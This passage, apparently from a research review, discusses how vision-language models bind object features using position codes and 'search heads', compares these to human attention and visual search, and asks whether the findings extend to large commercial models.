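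Buzeta and colleagues call binding by content "symbolic", while Assouel and colleagues use the word for codes that are independent of content. Their findings are compatible, because Buzeta and colleagues measured the role of a word's position in a text, and the codes Assouel and colleagues found refer to positions in a picture. A VLM could rely less on word order and still use locations in the picture to keep objects apart.

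### Do "attention" and "search" mean what they mean in psychology?

Human attention selects because its capacity is limited. An attention head is similar in one respect, since its weights add up to 1 and giving more weight to one token leaves less for the others. But the language model in Qwen2.5-VL-7B has 784 heads, which can favour different parts of the picture at the same time. Even if some heads favour an object, the model as a whole may not have selected it.

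The search heads come closer to attention in the psychological sense. They favour one object at a time, and changing which object they favour changes which one the model reports. The shared-feature codes also provide the same reason to handle objects separately that feature integration theory gives for people. But there is no evidence that limited capacity forces the model to choose between objects, such as poorer processing of one object when the model attends to another.

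"Search" reasonably describes what a pointing model does, since the model goes through locations in turn and the search heads control where it goes next. But it doesn't search as people do. People seem to skip items of the wrong colour, whereas the model's training examples went through objects in order of location, whatever their colour. The examples also ended as soon as the target appeared, so the model is following its training text when it stops there.

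When a model answers directly, "search" refers only to the task. The model may detect a target without examining objects one after another, as the copy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B that answered directly did.

### From small open models to the largest systems

The VLMs in these experiments have between 2 and 32 billion parameters, and most have fewer than 15 billion. Outsiders can't intervene on the internal states of commercial models such as GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, so they don't know whether those models use position codes or search heads.

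Some evidence suggests that different models use similar mechanisms. Assouel and colleagues found the same three stages in every model they tested, including models from different developers and models with 3 billion and 32 billion parameters. *Language Elicits Emergent Symbol Processing in Vision Foundation Models* (2026) reports that a vision network given the question along with the picture can also develop a three-stage process for binding features and finding the relevant object.

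But the details vary even among small models. The heads that matter for locating objects are in the early to middle layers of LLaVA-1.5 and in the middle to late layers of InternVL3.5. Large models may also avoid binding errors in more than one way. GPT-5.5 made very few errors in Wick's conjunction searches, perhaps because its position codes are clearer, because it checks objects one by one in its reasoning tokens, or because it binds features in some other way.

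Researchers can test some predictions without access to a model's internal states. For example, they could give a commercial model a picture and an unfinished list of coordinates that skips three objects, then ask it to continue the list. A model that only continues from the farthest object listed, as Molmo seems to, would never add the three skipped objects.
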